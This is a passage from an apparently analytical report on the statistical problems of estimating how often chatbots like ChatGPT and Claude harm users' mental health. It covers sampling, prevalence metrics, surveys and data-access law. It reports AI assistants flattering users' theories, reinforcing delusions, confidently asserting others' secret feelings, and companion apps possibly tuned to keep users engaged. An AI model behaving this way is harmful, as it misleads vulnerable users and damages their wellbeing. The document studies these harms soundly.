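If the samples differed only in how conversations were selected, the last column would be the selection ratio, and this ratio would depend on the outcome even within one sample. Using the ratio of 2 for vulnerability to correct the 1% for actualised distortion would give 0.5%, about ten times the rate in the random sample.

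But the samples come from different months, when people were using different models, and the researchers warn against comparing the absolute rates directly. The rate of actualised distortion among rated conversations had begun to fall after August. If it had reached 0.5% by December, the odds ratio would be about 10 instead of 21.

People may rate a conversation because it was unusually good or unusually bad. Longer conversations could also be more likely to enter the sample. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being rated, a conversation with five replies has a 0.5% chance of entering the sample, and one with 100 replies has a 9.5% chance. Many of the severe conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so they could be heavily overrepresented even if users rated replies at random.

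User ratings are a poor way to find harm, because a company that looked only at conversations rated thumbs-down would miss many in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average both for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential and for those in which users had adopted a false belief. Users with false beliefs may have thought Claude had helped them discover the truth. The share was below average only where users had come to regret an action or a judgement.

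### Why the reported rise is hard to interpret

Among the rated conversations, potentially disempowering ones became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic says near the beginning of its summary that the rate of such conversations is increasing, and further down that the increase may come from a change in who gives feedback and what they choose to rate.

Claude may have improved at ordinary tasks, so that fewer people complained about bad code and troubling conversations made up a larger share of the remaining ratings. The published numbers allow a rough check. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% of all ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Suppose there were 1,000 ratings in the first month, 20 of them for troubling conversations. If the 757 thumbs-up stayed constant and only complaints fell, there would be about 904 ratings a year later. The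 20 troubling conversations would then make up 2.2% of ratings instead of 2.0%. That change is too small to look like a sharp increase, so a fall in complaints is probably not the whole explanation.

But users may also have stopped praising routine work. If ratings of ordinary conversations fell by half, praise and complaints alike, the share of troubling conversations among those rated would nearly double, while the share of thumbs-up ratings would barely change. Software development made up a falling share of the rated conversations, but disempowerment potential also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift between subjects can't account for all of the increase. The people who give ratings within a subject may still have changed.

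The researchers couldn't determine why troubling conversations became more common in their sample. They drew almost the same number of rated conversations each month, about 42,857, and didn't report the total number of ratings or conversations, so they couldn't tell whether troubling conversations had increased or users had rated fewer of the others. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems, or new models may have behaved differently. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months.

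A random sample from each month would have removed the doubt about who gives feedback. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers could not go back and sample earlier months. In future, the company could classify a random sample every month and keep only the totals.

### From percentages to headcounts

Journalists and organisations soon turned the percentages into numbers of people. The Australian Psychological Society wrote that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The multiplication is correct, and the Society kept the word "possible". But because 0.07% is a rounded figure, the result could be anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000. With the error rates assumed above, the true number could be anywhere from zero to 1.2 million, and none of these numbers measures how many people became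 ill because of ChatGPT.

The Society also reported that 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation. OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so counting everyone who mentions suicidal thoughts would give a higher number.

Some users belong to more than one category, according to OpenAI, so adding the categories together counts them more than once. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the number of users with signs of serious mental health emergencies at roughly three million. This is probably the sum of OpenAI's three percentages, which is 0.37%, or 2.96 million people. If everyone with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning also showed heightened attachment, the total would be only 1.2 million. OpenAI also doesn't describe attachment to ChatGPT as an emergency. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*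 avoided the double counting by giving the three percentages separately, but it left out the word "possible" when describing the signs of psychosis or mania.

UnHerd (2025) combined more than a million weekly chats about suicide with the 91% score from OpenAI's suicide test, and called the implied risk staggering. Applying a 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would mean that 108,000 people get bad replies each week. But the 9% comes from conversations OpenAI chose because they were hard. If the failure rate in ordinary traffic were 0.5%, 6,000 people would get bad replies each week, which would still be a serious problem.

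Similar claims followed the study of Claude. Futurism presented the study as a first indication of how widespread AI psychosis is, citing a rate of one conversation in 1,300. That figure is the rate of severe reality distortion potential, which describes Claude's replies, not the user's state of mind. It includes fabricated information and some confident claims about what another person secretly thinks. Other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of moderate and severe reality distortion. If Claude wrongly assures a user that a colleague loves them, the user may be badly misled without being psychotic.

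OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of illness in a week, while the 0.076% from Sharma and colleagues is the share of Claude conversations in which the assistant behaved badly. The two figures are close by coincidence, as was also the case with Vanderbilt's patients.

The Decoder repeated an estimate of 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues had calculated this by applying Claude's rate to an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. A real chatbot of that size might have a very different rate, because its model behaves differently and people use it for other things. Suppose that 8% of relationship conversations and 1% of all others have moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The overall rate is 1.35% if relationships make up 5% of conversations, and 2.4% if they make up 20%.

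Estimates also go out of date. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, reports that people use ChatGPT more often than before and that its users are more diverse. If each conversation had a one in 10,000 chance of containing signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.07% of people who had seven conversations a week would show such signs at least once in a given week. With 14 conversations, the figure would be about 0.14%, even though the chance per conversation had not changed. It is therefore unsafe to apply the 2025 estimate of 0.07% to 900 million users and conclude that 630,000 people are affected.

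Some clinicians think OpenAI understates the danger. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation in which they pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5% to 15% of the population. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people. This is consistent with the figure of 560,000, since most people prone to delusional thinking are not in a crisis in any given week. But research on who might come to harm later should study the larger group.

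### What the traffic doesn't show

A company sees what users type but rarely learns what happens afterwards. Suppose ChatGPT encourages a man's belief that his neighbours are poisoning him, and he closes the app, attacks one of them and never logs in again. In the company's data, he looks the same as any other customer who lost interest.

Harm that builds up over many conversations is also hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus rate each conversation in isolation and instructed it to consider how often a problem occurs within that conversation. If Claude flatters a user's theory 40 times in one long conversation, the rating may well be severe. If the same flattery is spread over 40 short conversations, Claude Opus may rate each one mild, even if the user ends up with the same delusion. Dependence may be especially easy to miss for the same reason.

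Sampling conversations at random also gives more weight to frequent users, and Sharma and colleagues didn't link conversations by user. Their 720 conversations with actualised reality distortion could therefore come from 720 people or far fewer.

Finally, the sample covers only Claude's consumer service. A companion app designed for romance may attract lonelier users, and its developer may train the chatbot to keep them talking. Neither company's rates would apply to such an app.

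### The conflict of interest

The companies that publish these rates also sell the assistants. They choose what to measure and when to publish it, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. OpenAI released its percentages when it announced that it had reduced bad replies by 65% to 80%.

The next day, as the ethicist Irina Raicu noted, the New York Times published an essay by Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had studied Allan Brooks's chats. Adler argued that people deserve more than a company's word that it has dealt with such problems. He also criticised OpenAI for giving no rates from earlier months, which people would need to tell whether the situation had improved. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the essay.

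OpenAI may not have had comparable earlier rates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that the company's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A company that doesn't look for a problem has no rate to publish, and readers can easily mistake the missing figure for evidence that the problem is rare.

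Even when a company studies a problem, the findings may conflict with its commercial plans. Another part of the investigation, which the MIT Media Lab reproduced, describes a study that the lab carried out with OpenAI. The study had troubling findings about heavy users, and safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the company did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe harm. The objection may have been reasonable, but OpenAI was deciding how much evidence was enough, and it would lose usage if people took more breaks.

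A conflict of interest doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, or whether any error makes them too high or too low. Anthropic's researchers published results unflattering to their employer, including the finding that users often like the replies that may mislead them. They also released their prompts and rating instructions, so others can apply the same scales to public collections such as WildChat and dispute the definitions. Checking the 0.076% figure would require access to Claude's traffic.

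## Sampling methods from research on social media platforms

Years before ChatGPT existed, social media companies were estimating how much harmful material people saw. They too started by counting the cases they happened to catch, and some later switched to random samples. Outside researchers have also found ways to measure exposure without the companies' help.

### From removals to prevalence

Platforms used to report mainly how much content they had removed. YouTube removed more than 83 million videos between 2018 and early 2021, according to The Jakarta Post's *YouTube says rule-breaking videos get scant views* (2021). Such totals are hard to interpret. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that removals of hate speech can rise because hate speech has increased, moderators are working harder or the rules have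 changed.

Companies also report the proactive rate, the share of removed items that they found before any user complained. For hate speech on Facebook it was over 97% in 2021, but Facebook (2021) conceded that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40, of which it found 39 itself. The proactive rate is 97.5%, but 960 messages are still up. The 4% removal rate in this example is within the range of a leaked internal estimate, mentioned in Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, that Facebook acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech.

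Facebook therefore adopted a different measure, which it explained in Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018):

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules / all views of content

YouTube has published a similar figure, the violative view rate, since April 2021. The rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. In 2023, Wei and colleagues knew of only one other company, Snap, that published prevalence.

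Pinterest calculates the prevalence of policy-violating content every day but keeps the levels confidential. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), Pinterest engineers report that prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Because Pinterest has both measures, this is direct evidence that user reports are a poor guide to how much harmful material people see.

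### Why platforms count views

If a site has 999 harmless posts with 100 views each and one harmful post with 100,000 views, only 0.1% of its posts are harmful, but that post accounts for about half of all views. Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. It accordingly samples posts in proportion to their views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one view.

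A chatbot's reply usually has one reader and can't spread widely unless somebody posts it elsewhere, so the nearest equivalent of prevalence is the share of replies that are harmful. Like any rate per message, this share doesn't show how many people are affected.

Dobi and colleagues suggest a second measure, user reach, which is the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating item. A company can estimate it by sampling users and then sampling what each of them saw. For chatbots, the second step should cover as much of each person's history as possible. If someone has 50 conversations in a month and one is harmful, a reviewer who reads five of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Reviewing the whole month would also reveal harm that builds up over many conversations, but a person or software would have to read everything the user discussed that month.

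### Recent values and outside reviews

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes the company's procedure for Facebook and Instagram. At least two people label each sampled item, and a third decides if they disagree. The sample covers the parts of the two services that receive more than 90% of views, but not every language. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. The newer figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google (2022).

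| Content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | October–December 2021 | at most 0.05% |
| All violations except spam, YouTube | July–September 2022 | 0.10–0.11% |

These rates depend on the labels as well as the content. In late 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. An AI company that improves its classifier for delusions could produce a similar false trend. It can avoid this by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a while.

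Outsiders have reviewed these metrics several times, but with limited access. An advisory group that Facebook set up examined its method in 2019. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), the group had no access to user data and did not audit the underlying data. The accountants Ernst & Young later found Meta's calculations for the last quarter of 2021 "fairly stated, in all material respects", but expressed no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly. Google paid Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess YouTube's method. He calls it statistically sound in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), but he did not see the underlying data or evaluate the reviewers' work.

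The conclusion of Barnett's report also understates the rate for early 2021 by a factor of 18. It gives the rate as about 0.01%, or one view in 10,000, but his table gives 0.18%, about one in 550. He may have copied the margin of error, which was 0.01 percentage points.

None of these reviewers relabelled a sample of the content, though that would have been the most useful check. An AI company could let independent clinicians relabel a few hundred of the conversations it used to calculate its published rates, including some it had labelled harmless.

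### Stratified sampling for rare harms

Nearly all the items that reviewers label in a simple random sample are harmless. Stratified sampling reduces this wasted effort. A classifier scores every item, and the company divides the items into groups, or strata, by score. Reviewers then label a random sample from each stratum, covering a larger share of the items in high-scoring strata. To correct for this oversampling, the company weights each labelled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

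Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations in a month and a classifier flags 20,000 of them. Reviewers label 1,000 flagged conversations and find 300 harmful. Each flagged conversation had a one in 20 chance of selection, so each harmful one stands for 20:

300 × 20 = 6,000 harmful conversations

Allowing for chance, the flagged conversations probably include between 5,400 and 6,600 harmful ones. The reviewers also label 1,000 of the 9,980,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful. The estimate for the whole service is therefore 6,000 harmful conversations, or 0.06%. If those 6,000 were the only harmful conversations, a simple random sample of 2,000 would contain about one of them on average and would have a 30% chance of containing none.

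The classifier's score only affects how likely reviewers are to see a conversation. Wei and colleagues stress that if the classifier is poor, the estimate is less precise but still right on average. In their test on 1.7 million comments from news sites, the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

YouTube uses five strata, four for different levels of risk and one for videos without a score. Barnett tried its method on an invented population in which 0.20% of views broke the rules:

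| Stratum | Share of all views | Rate of violations | Views labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

With these 4,000 labels, the estimate for a single day has a typical error of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 labels to match that. The gain is limited because the lowest-risk stratum, despite its very low violation rate, is so large that it contains a fifth of the violations. Daily errors largely cancel out over a three-month quarter, which is how YouTube reduces its margin of error to about 0.01 percentage points.

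Pinterest goes further and gives each item its own chance of selection, roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. In production, the share of violating items in the samples was six to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Without it, the weights couldn't correct for violating items that the classifier missed.

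Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Items with low scores were then so unlikely to be selected, and therefore had such large weights, that a few of them could dominate the estimate.

### What the unflagged conversations could hide

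In the example, reviewers found nothing harmful in 1,000 unflagged conversations, but this doesn't mean that there was nothing to find. If a share q of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq)

If the true rate of cases is q, the chance that a random sample of n contains none falls to 5% when nq is about 3. So when a random sample contains no cases, the upper 95% limit for the true rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

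For 1,000 labels, the limit is 0.3%. Applied to 9,980,000 conversations, it allows for up to about 30,000 harmful ones that the classifier missed. The total could therefore be 6,000 or 36,000, and in the second case, five sixths of the harm would be in conversations that the classifier passed as safe. More labels narrow the range:

| Unflagged conversations labelled, none harmful | Harmful ones that could still be hidden |
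|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to about 30,000 |
| 5,000 | up to about 6,000 |
| 10,000 | up to about 3,000 |
| 50,000 | up to about 600 |

Researchers would therefore need 5,000 labels to show that the classifier missed no more harm than it caught, and 50,000 to show that it missed no more than a tenth as much. At two minutes per conversation, labeling 50,000 would take about 1,700 hours.

The reviewers may find some harmful conversations. If 3,000 are hidden, a sample of 10,000 will contain three on average. Finding three would give an estimate of about 3,000, with a 95% range from roughly 600 to 8,750. In the smaller sample of 1,000, a single harmful conversation would count as 9,980 harmful ones and more than double the estimate for the whole service.

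A single mistake by a reviewer would have the same effect. If reviewers wrongly judged one in 1,000 harmless conversations to be harmful, they would add about 10,000 false cases. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also investigate any sudden rise before treating it as real.

A company can label fewer items if it also uses a classifier's scores to estimate prevalence. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) uses a small labelled set to estimate how the chance of a violation depends on the score, then applies that relationship to every item to calculate an upper limit for prevalence. This limit can be much lower than the one from the rule of three, but it assumes that the estimated relationship is right at low scores, where reviewers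 have seen the fewest violations. A classifier trained on examples of dramatic delusions might give low scores to a less obvious harm that nobody had thought to look for.

### Browser panels

Researchers can also collect data without relying on the company by recruiting a panel of people who agree to install software that records their browsing. The panel provides the denominator for their estimates, and the researchers decide what counts as harmful.

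In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the YouTube viewing of 1,181 American adults in 2020. About 15% watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel, a category that included channels popular with the far right, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. But about 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 79% of the time spent on alternative ones.

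Visits to untrustworthy news sites were less concentrated. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) used browsing data from 2,525 Americans during the 2016 election campaign and estimated that 44.3% of adults visited at least one such site. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) repeated the analysis for 2020 with 1,151 people and found that the share of people who visited such a site had fallen to 26.2%.

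If harmful conversations with chatbots are as concentrated as extremist viewing, a small panel will give unreliable results. In a panel of 1,181, 0.6% is about seven people, so the result could have changed noticeably if two of them had declined to take part. For a harm that affects one user in 1,000, researchers would need a panel of about 15,000 to estimate the rate to within half its value.

Panels are also self-selected, though less severely than collections of donated logs, because researchers invite people without asking whether anything bad has happened to them. A browser extension doesn't record what people type into an app on their phone.

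Researchers have begun to study chatbot use through browsing histories. A study published in 2025 in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* collected them from students and members of the general public. AI sites made up about 1% of the students' page visits and less than 0.5% of the public's. Browsing histories can show who uses a chatbot and when, but not what the chatbot replies. To measure harmful replies, researchers would need an extension that records the text of conversations, as the YouTube extension recorded which videos people watched.

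### Legal access to company data

Companies can end voluntary access at any time. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Under Article 40(4), researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public if they need it to study "systemic risks" such as harm to users' mental well-being. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. Researchers can request publicly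 accessible data under Article 40(12) without this vetting.

The EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 to obtain data from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, a note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, so the rules don't yet cover companion apps or assistants such as Claude.

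The category fits ChatGPT awkwardly. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that regulators chose it partly because the Act has no category for large AI services. The designation depends on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but delusions and dependence develop mostly in ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But they also mention Snapchat, which the EU designated for its social network, not its private messages. OpenAI could use that precedent to argue that chats aren't covered.

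Article 40(12) will be of little help, because almost the only public chats are those that users choose to share, and these have the problems of self-selection. Article 40(4) is more promising, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

Even researchers whose requests succeed may not get conversations. The Act never defines "data", and companies tend to interpret the word as ready-made, anonymised totals, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026). A total from OpenAI's own classifier would be another percentage, like the 0.07%, that researchers couldn't check. To estimate a rate independently, they would need either a random sample of conversations or permission to run their own classifier and label some of the results.

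### Privacy

The main objection to such access is that people tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) notes that chats are also more revealing than search queries, because users describe their symptoms or legal troubles in detail and add more over a long conversation. Removing names is therefore not enough, since a man who mentions his village, his job and his divorce may still be easy to identify.

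EU privacy law requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a very large platform that identifies systemic risks is likely to have to carry out a formal data protection assessment.

The company can keep the conversations on its own computers, run the researchers' classifier on all of them, and release only the totals. It can also add a little random noise to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. Noise of about ten hardly affects a count of 6,000 but would make a count of three in a small country useless.

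Totals alone don't show how often the classifier is wrong, so somebody still has to read some of the chats. Stratified sampling could limit these to 1,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations, or 0.06% of the 10 million in the example. Reviewers could read them in a secure room or on a computer that doesn't allow copying. But a flagged conversation would have a one in 20 chance of being read, compared with one in 2,000 for an unflagged one, so people in distress would be the most likely to lose some privacy.

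Asking each user for permission would respect their wishes better, but it would bring back self-selection. A company could instead ask a random sample of users before anyone knows who will come to harm, and report how many refused.

Reviewers also need a rule for emergencies. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and takes no action against posts or users because of them. Taking no action would be hard to defend if a reviewer found a plan for suicide in a conversation from the day before, so researchers and the company would have to agree beforehand on who should contact the user and how quickly.

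## Surveys, cohort studies and trials

Researchers running surveys, cohort studies and trials can choose participants before anyone knows whom a chatbot has harmed, so people with a bad experience are no more likely to be selected than others. They can also ask about events that may never appear in a chat log, such as losing a job. However, severe harm is rare, so a few mistaken answers or missing participants can completely change the result.

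### How many people turn to chatbots for support

In spring 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked 2,028 adults how often they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had done so in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If weekly and daily were separate answers, at least 12% used AI this way every week.

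AISI calls the survey representative because respondents matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. But the same 2,028 people were recruited for a trial in which they would talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who avoid chatbots had little reason to join the trial, so the survey's figures may be too high for UK adults in general.

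Two surveys of young Americans used panels that started from random samples of households. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said they had. The later survey by McBain and colleagues, which gave the 19.2% figure, asked almost the same question.

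| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Share of invited people who responded | 49.8% | 58.4% |
| Had ever asked AI for such advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Asked at least monthly, as a share of those users | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Asked at least monthly, as a share of all respondents | 8.6% | 8.2% |

McBain and colleagues describe the change as an increase of almost half in a year. They date the first survey to 2024, but the original article gives February and March 2025, so the gap was only about nine months. More importantly, the share who asked at least monthly did not rise, and all the growth was among people who had asked once or only occasionally. The share who have ever asked is a poor measure of a trend, because someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 still counts years later.

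Small differences in the question and the sample can greatly change estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of UK adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Research for another charity, Mind, found that one in five had done so in the past 12 months, according to *Mind publishes new resources on impact of AI on mental health*, from the health information body PIF. Bernaerts and colleagues list other results, from 5% of 428 US students in early 2024 to 49% of 499 US adults with a past or present mental health condition. For a given number of harmed people, the estimated risk per user is almost twice as high when the number of users is based on Mind's figure as when it is based on Mental Health UK's.

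### Surveys that ask about harm

Mental Health UK's poll is one of the few that asked about harm as well as use. The polling company Censuswide questioned 2,000 people aged 16 and over in October and November 2025. Among those who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions. The same share reported receiving harmful information about suicide, 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% said it had made them more anxious or depressed. These users could also report benefits, and 66% found chatbots helpful, while 20% said one had helped them avoid a possible crisis.

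Since 37% of the sample had used a chatbot in this way, the 11% is only about 80 people. It also implies that a chatbot has triggered or worsened psychotic symptoms in about 4% of all UK adults. That is roughly 150 times Jongsma and colleagues' estimate of the share of people who develop a psychotic disorder each year. The two numbers needn't match, because symptoms are much more common than disorders and the poll wasn't limited to the past year.

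The equal shares are more suspicious, because one would expect many more users to become anxious than to hallucinate. This could happen if about a tenth of users ticked boxes without much thought, or if many took "symptoms of psychosis" to include any strange or racing thoughts. Mental Health UK's announcement doesn't quote the exact question, so readers can't judge how easy it was to misunderstand.

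In July 2025, Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, taking whoever responded to a listing on Prolific. After exclusions, 28% scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis. Among AI users in that group, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences, such as having paranoid thoughts about AI or using it to reinforce grandiose beliefs.

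These percentages measure possible signs of distress, not harm from conversations with AI. Someone may agree with a paranoid-sounding statement about AI because they distrust how companies collect data. Others may have had the belief for years before mentioning it to a chatbot. The high-risk group also had about 2.6 times the odds of using AI several times a day, but a one-time survey can't show whether the use or the symptoms came first.

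### Careless "yes" answers

Suppose a chatbot has harmed 0.1% of its users, and every harmed user says so in a survey. If 1% of the other users tick "yes" by mistake, a survey of 10,000 users will contain ten true reports and about 100 false ones. The estimated rate of harm would be 1.1%, and about nine out of ten reports would be false.

The same carelessness does little damage when the experience is common:

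| True rate | Rate in the survey | Share of "yes" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 99% |

False reports and false denials of harm don't cancel out, because far more people can wrongly say "yes" than can wrongly say "no". If five of the ten harmed people denied it, reports would fall only from 110 to 105. The same respondents can therefore provide a fairly good estimate of how many people use chatbots for support but a useless estimate of how many have become delusional.

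The error rate could plausibly be higher than 1%. Buck and Maheux removed 44 people, or 4.4% of their sample, for failing at least one of two attention-check questions. If half of such people ticked any given box, they would add about two percentage points of false reports. That would explain only part of Mental Health UK's 11%, unless its respondents were much more careless. Real harm and misunderstood questions could both have contributed to the rest, and attention checks don't detect people who read a question carefully but misunderstand it.

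Researchers can estimate the rate of false "yes" answers by including a question to which nobody can truthfully answer "yes", such as whether the respondent has used a chatbot that doesn't exist. If 1.1% report harm and 1.0% report using the invented chatbot, the true rate of harm may be about 0.1%. But with 10,000 respondents, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4%. Interviewing the 110 people who reported harm would be better, since most of those who ticked the box by accident would have no incident to describe.

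### "You or someone you know"

Some surveys also ask about other people. *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 13.7% of respondents had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. When the survey also counted relatives, colleagues, acquaintances and online contacts, nearly 60% knew someone who had shared, or shown signs of, a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot.

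The 60% is easy to mistake for a sign that such experiences are common. If a share p of people have had one and each respondent knows m people, the chance of knowing at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If only 0.15% of people were affected and each respondent had 600 acquaintances, about 59% of respondents would know an affected person. A question that asks whether "you or someone you know" has come to harm has the same problem. One man who tells all his coworkers that he receives messages from another dimension could produce dozens of "yes" answers.

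The network scale-up method turns such knowledge into a rate. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues developed it after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, when they wanted to estimate the number of deaths. Researchers using it ask how many affected people each respondent knows, not just whether they know any, and then calculate:

estimated rate = affected people known to all respondents / all people known to all respondents

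Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers estimate the number by asking how many people they know in groups whose size is on record. If one adult in 300 is a nurse and respondents know two nurses on average, they probably know about 600 adults each. Together, 2,000 such respondents would know 1.2 million people, counting each person once for every respondent who knows them. If the respondents report 480 harmed acquaintances, the estimated rate is 0.04%. Someone ten respondents know is counted ten times in both the numerator and the denominator, so well-known cases don't inflate the result as they do with a yes-or-no question.

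The method can also count people who would never answer a survey themselves, such as those in hospital or those who still believe the delusion. Careless answers also distort the estimate less. If one respondent in 100 invented a case, that would add only 20 cases to the 480.

Its weakness is that people don't know everything about their acquaintances. If they hear about only a third of the cases, the true rate in the example is 0.12%. If harmed people also have half as many acquaintances as everyone else, which is plausible for those who have withdrawn into conversations with a chatbot, the rate is 0.24%. Respondents can also count people who weren't harmed. If they did this for one acquaintance in 5,000, half of the 480 cases would be false.

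### Following Character.AI users for a year

A cohort study follows the same people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and invited them back about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the end of that year, or more for companionship, spent less time with other people in person and had slightly lower well-being.

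The study gives weaker evidence about cause and effect than its year of follow-up suggests. The researchers wanted to test whether in-person contact linked chatbot use to well-being, but they measured contact only in the second survey and compared it with use and well-being from that same survey. People who became unhappy during the year may have seen their friends less and turned to chatbots as a result. After the researchers adjusted for chatbot use at the end of the year, use at the start had no clear link with later well-being.

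Only 439 people, or 37.1%, completed the second survey, mainly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific and the researchers couldn't contact them. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. Single people made up 40.6% of the original sample and 51.9% of those who returned.

Losing heavy users and happy users can create a false link between heavy use and unhappiness, depending on how the two combine. Suppose that these are the chances of returning:

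| | Low well-being | High well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Light use | 50% | 40% |
| Heavy use | 40% | 20% |

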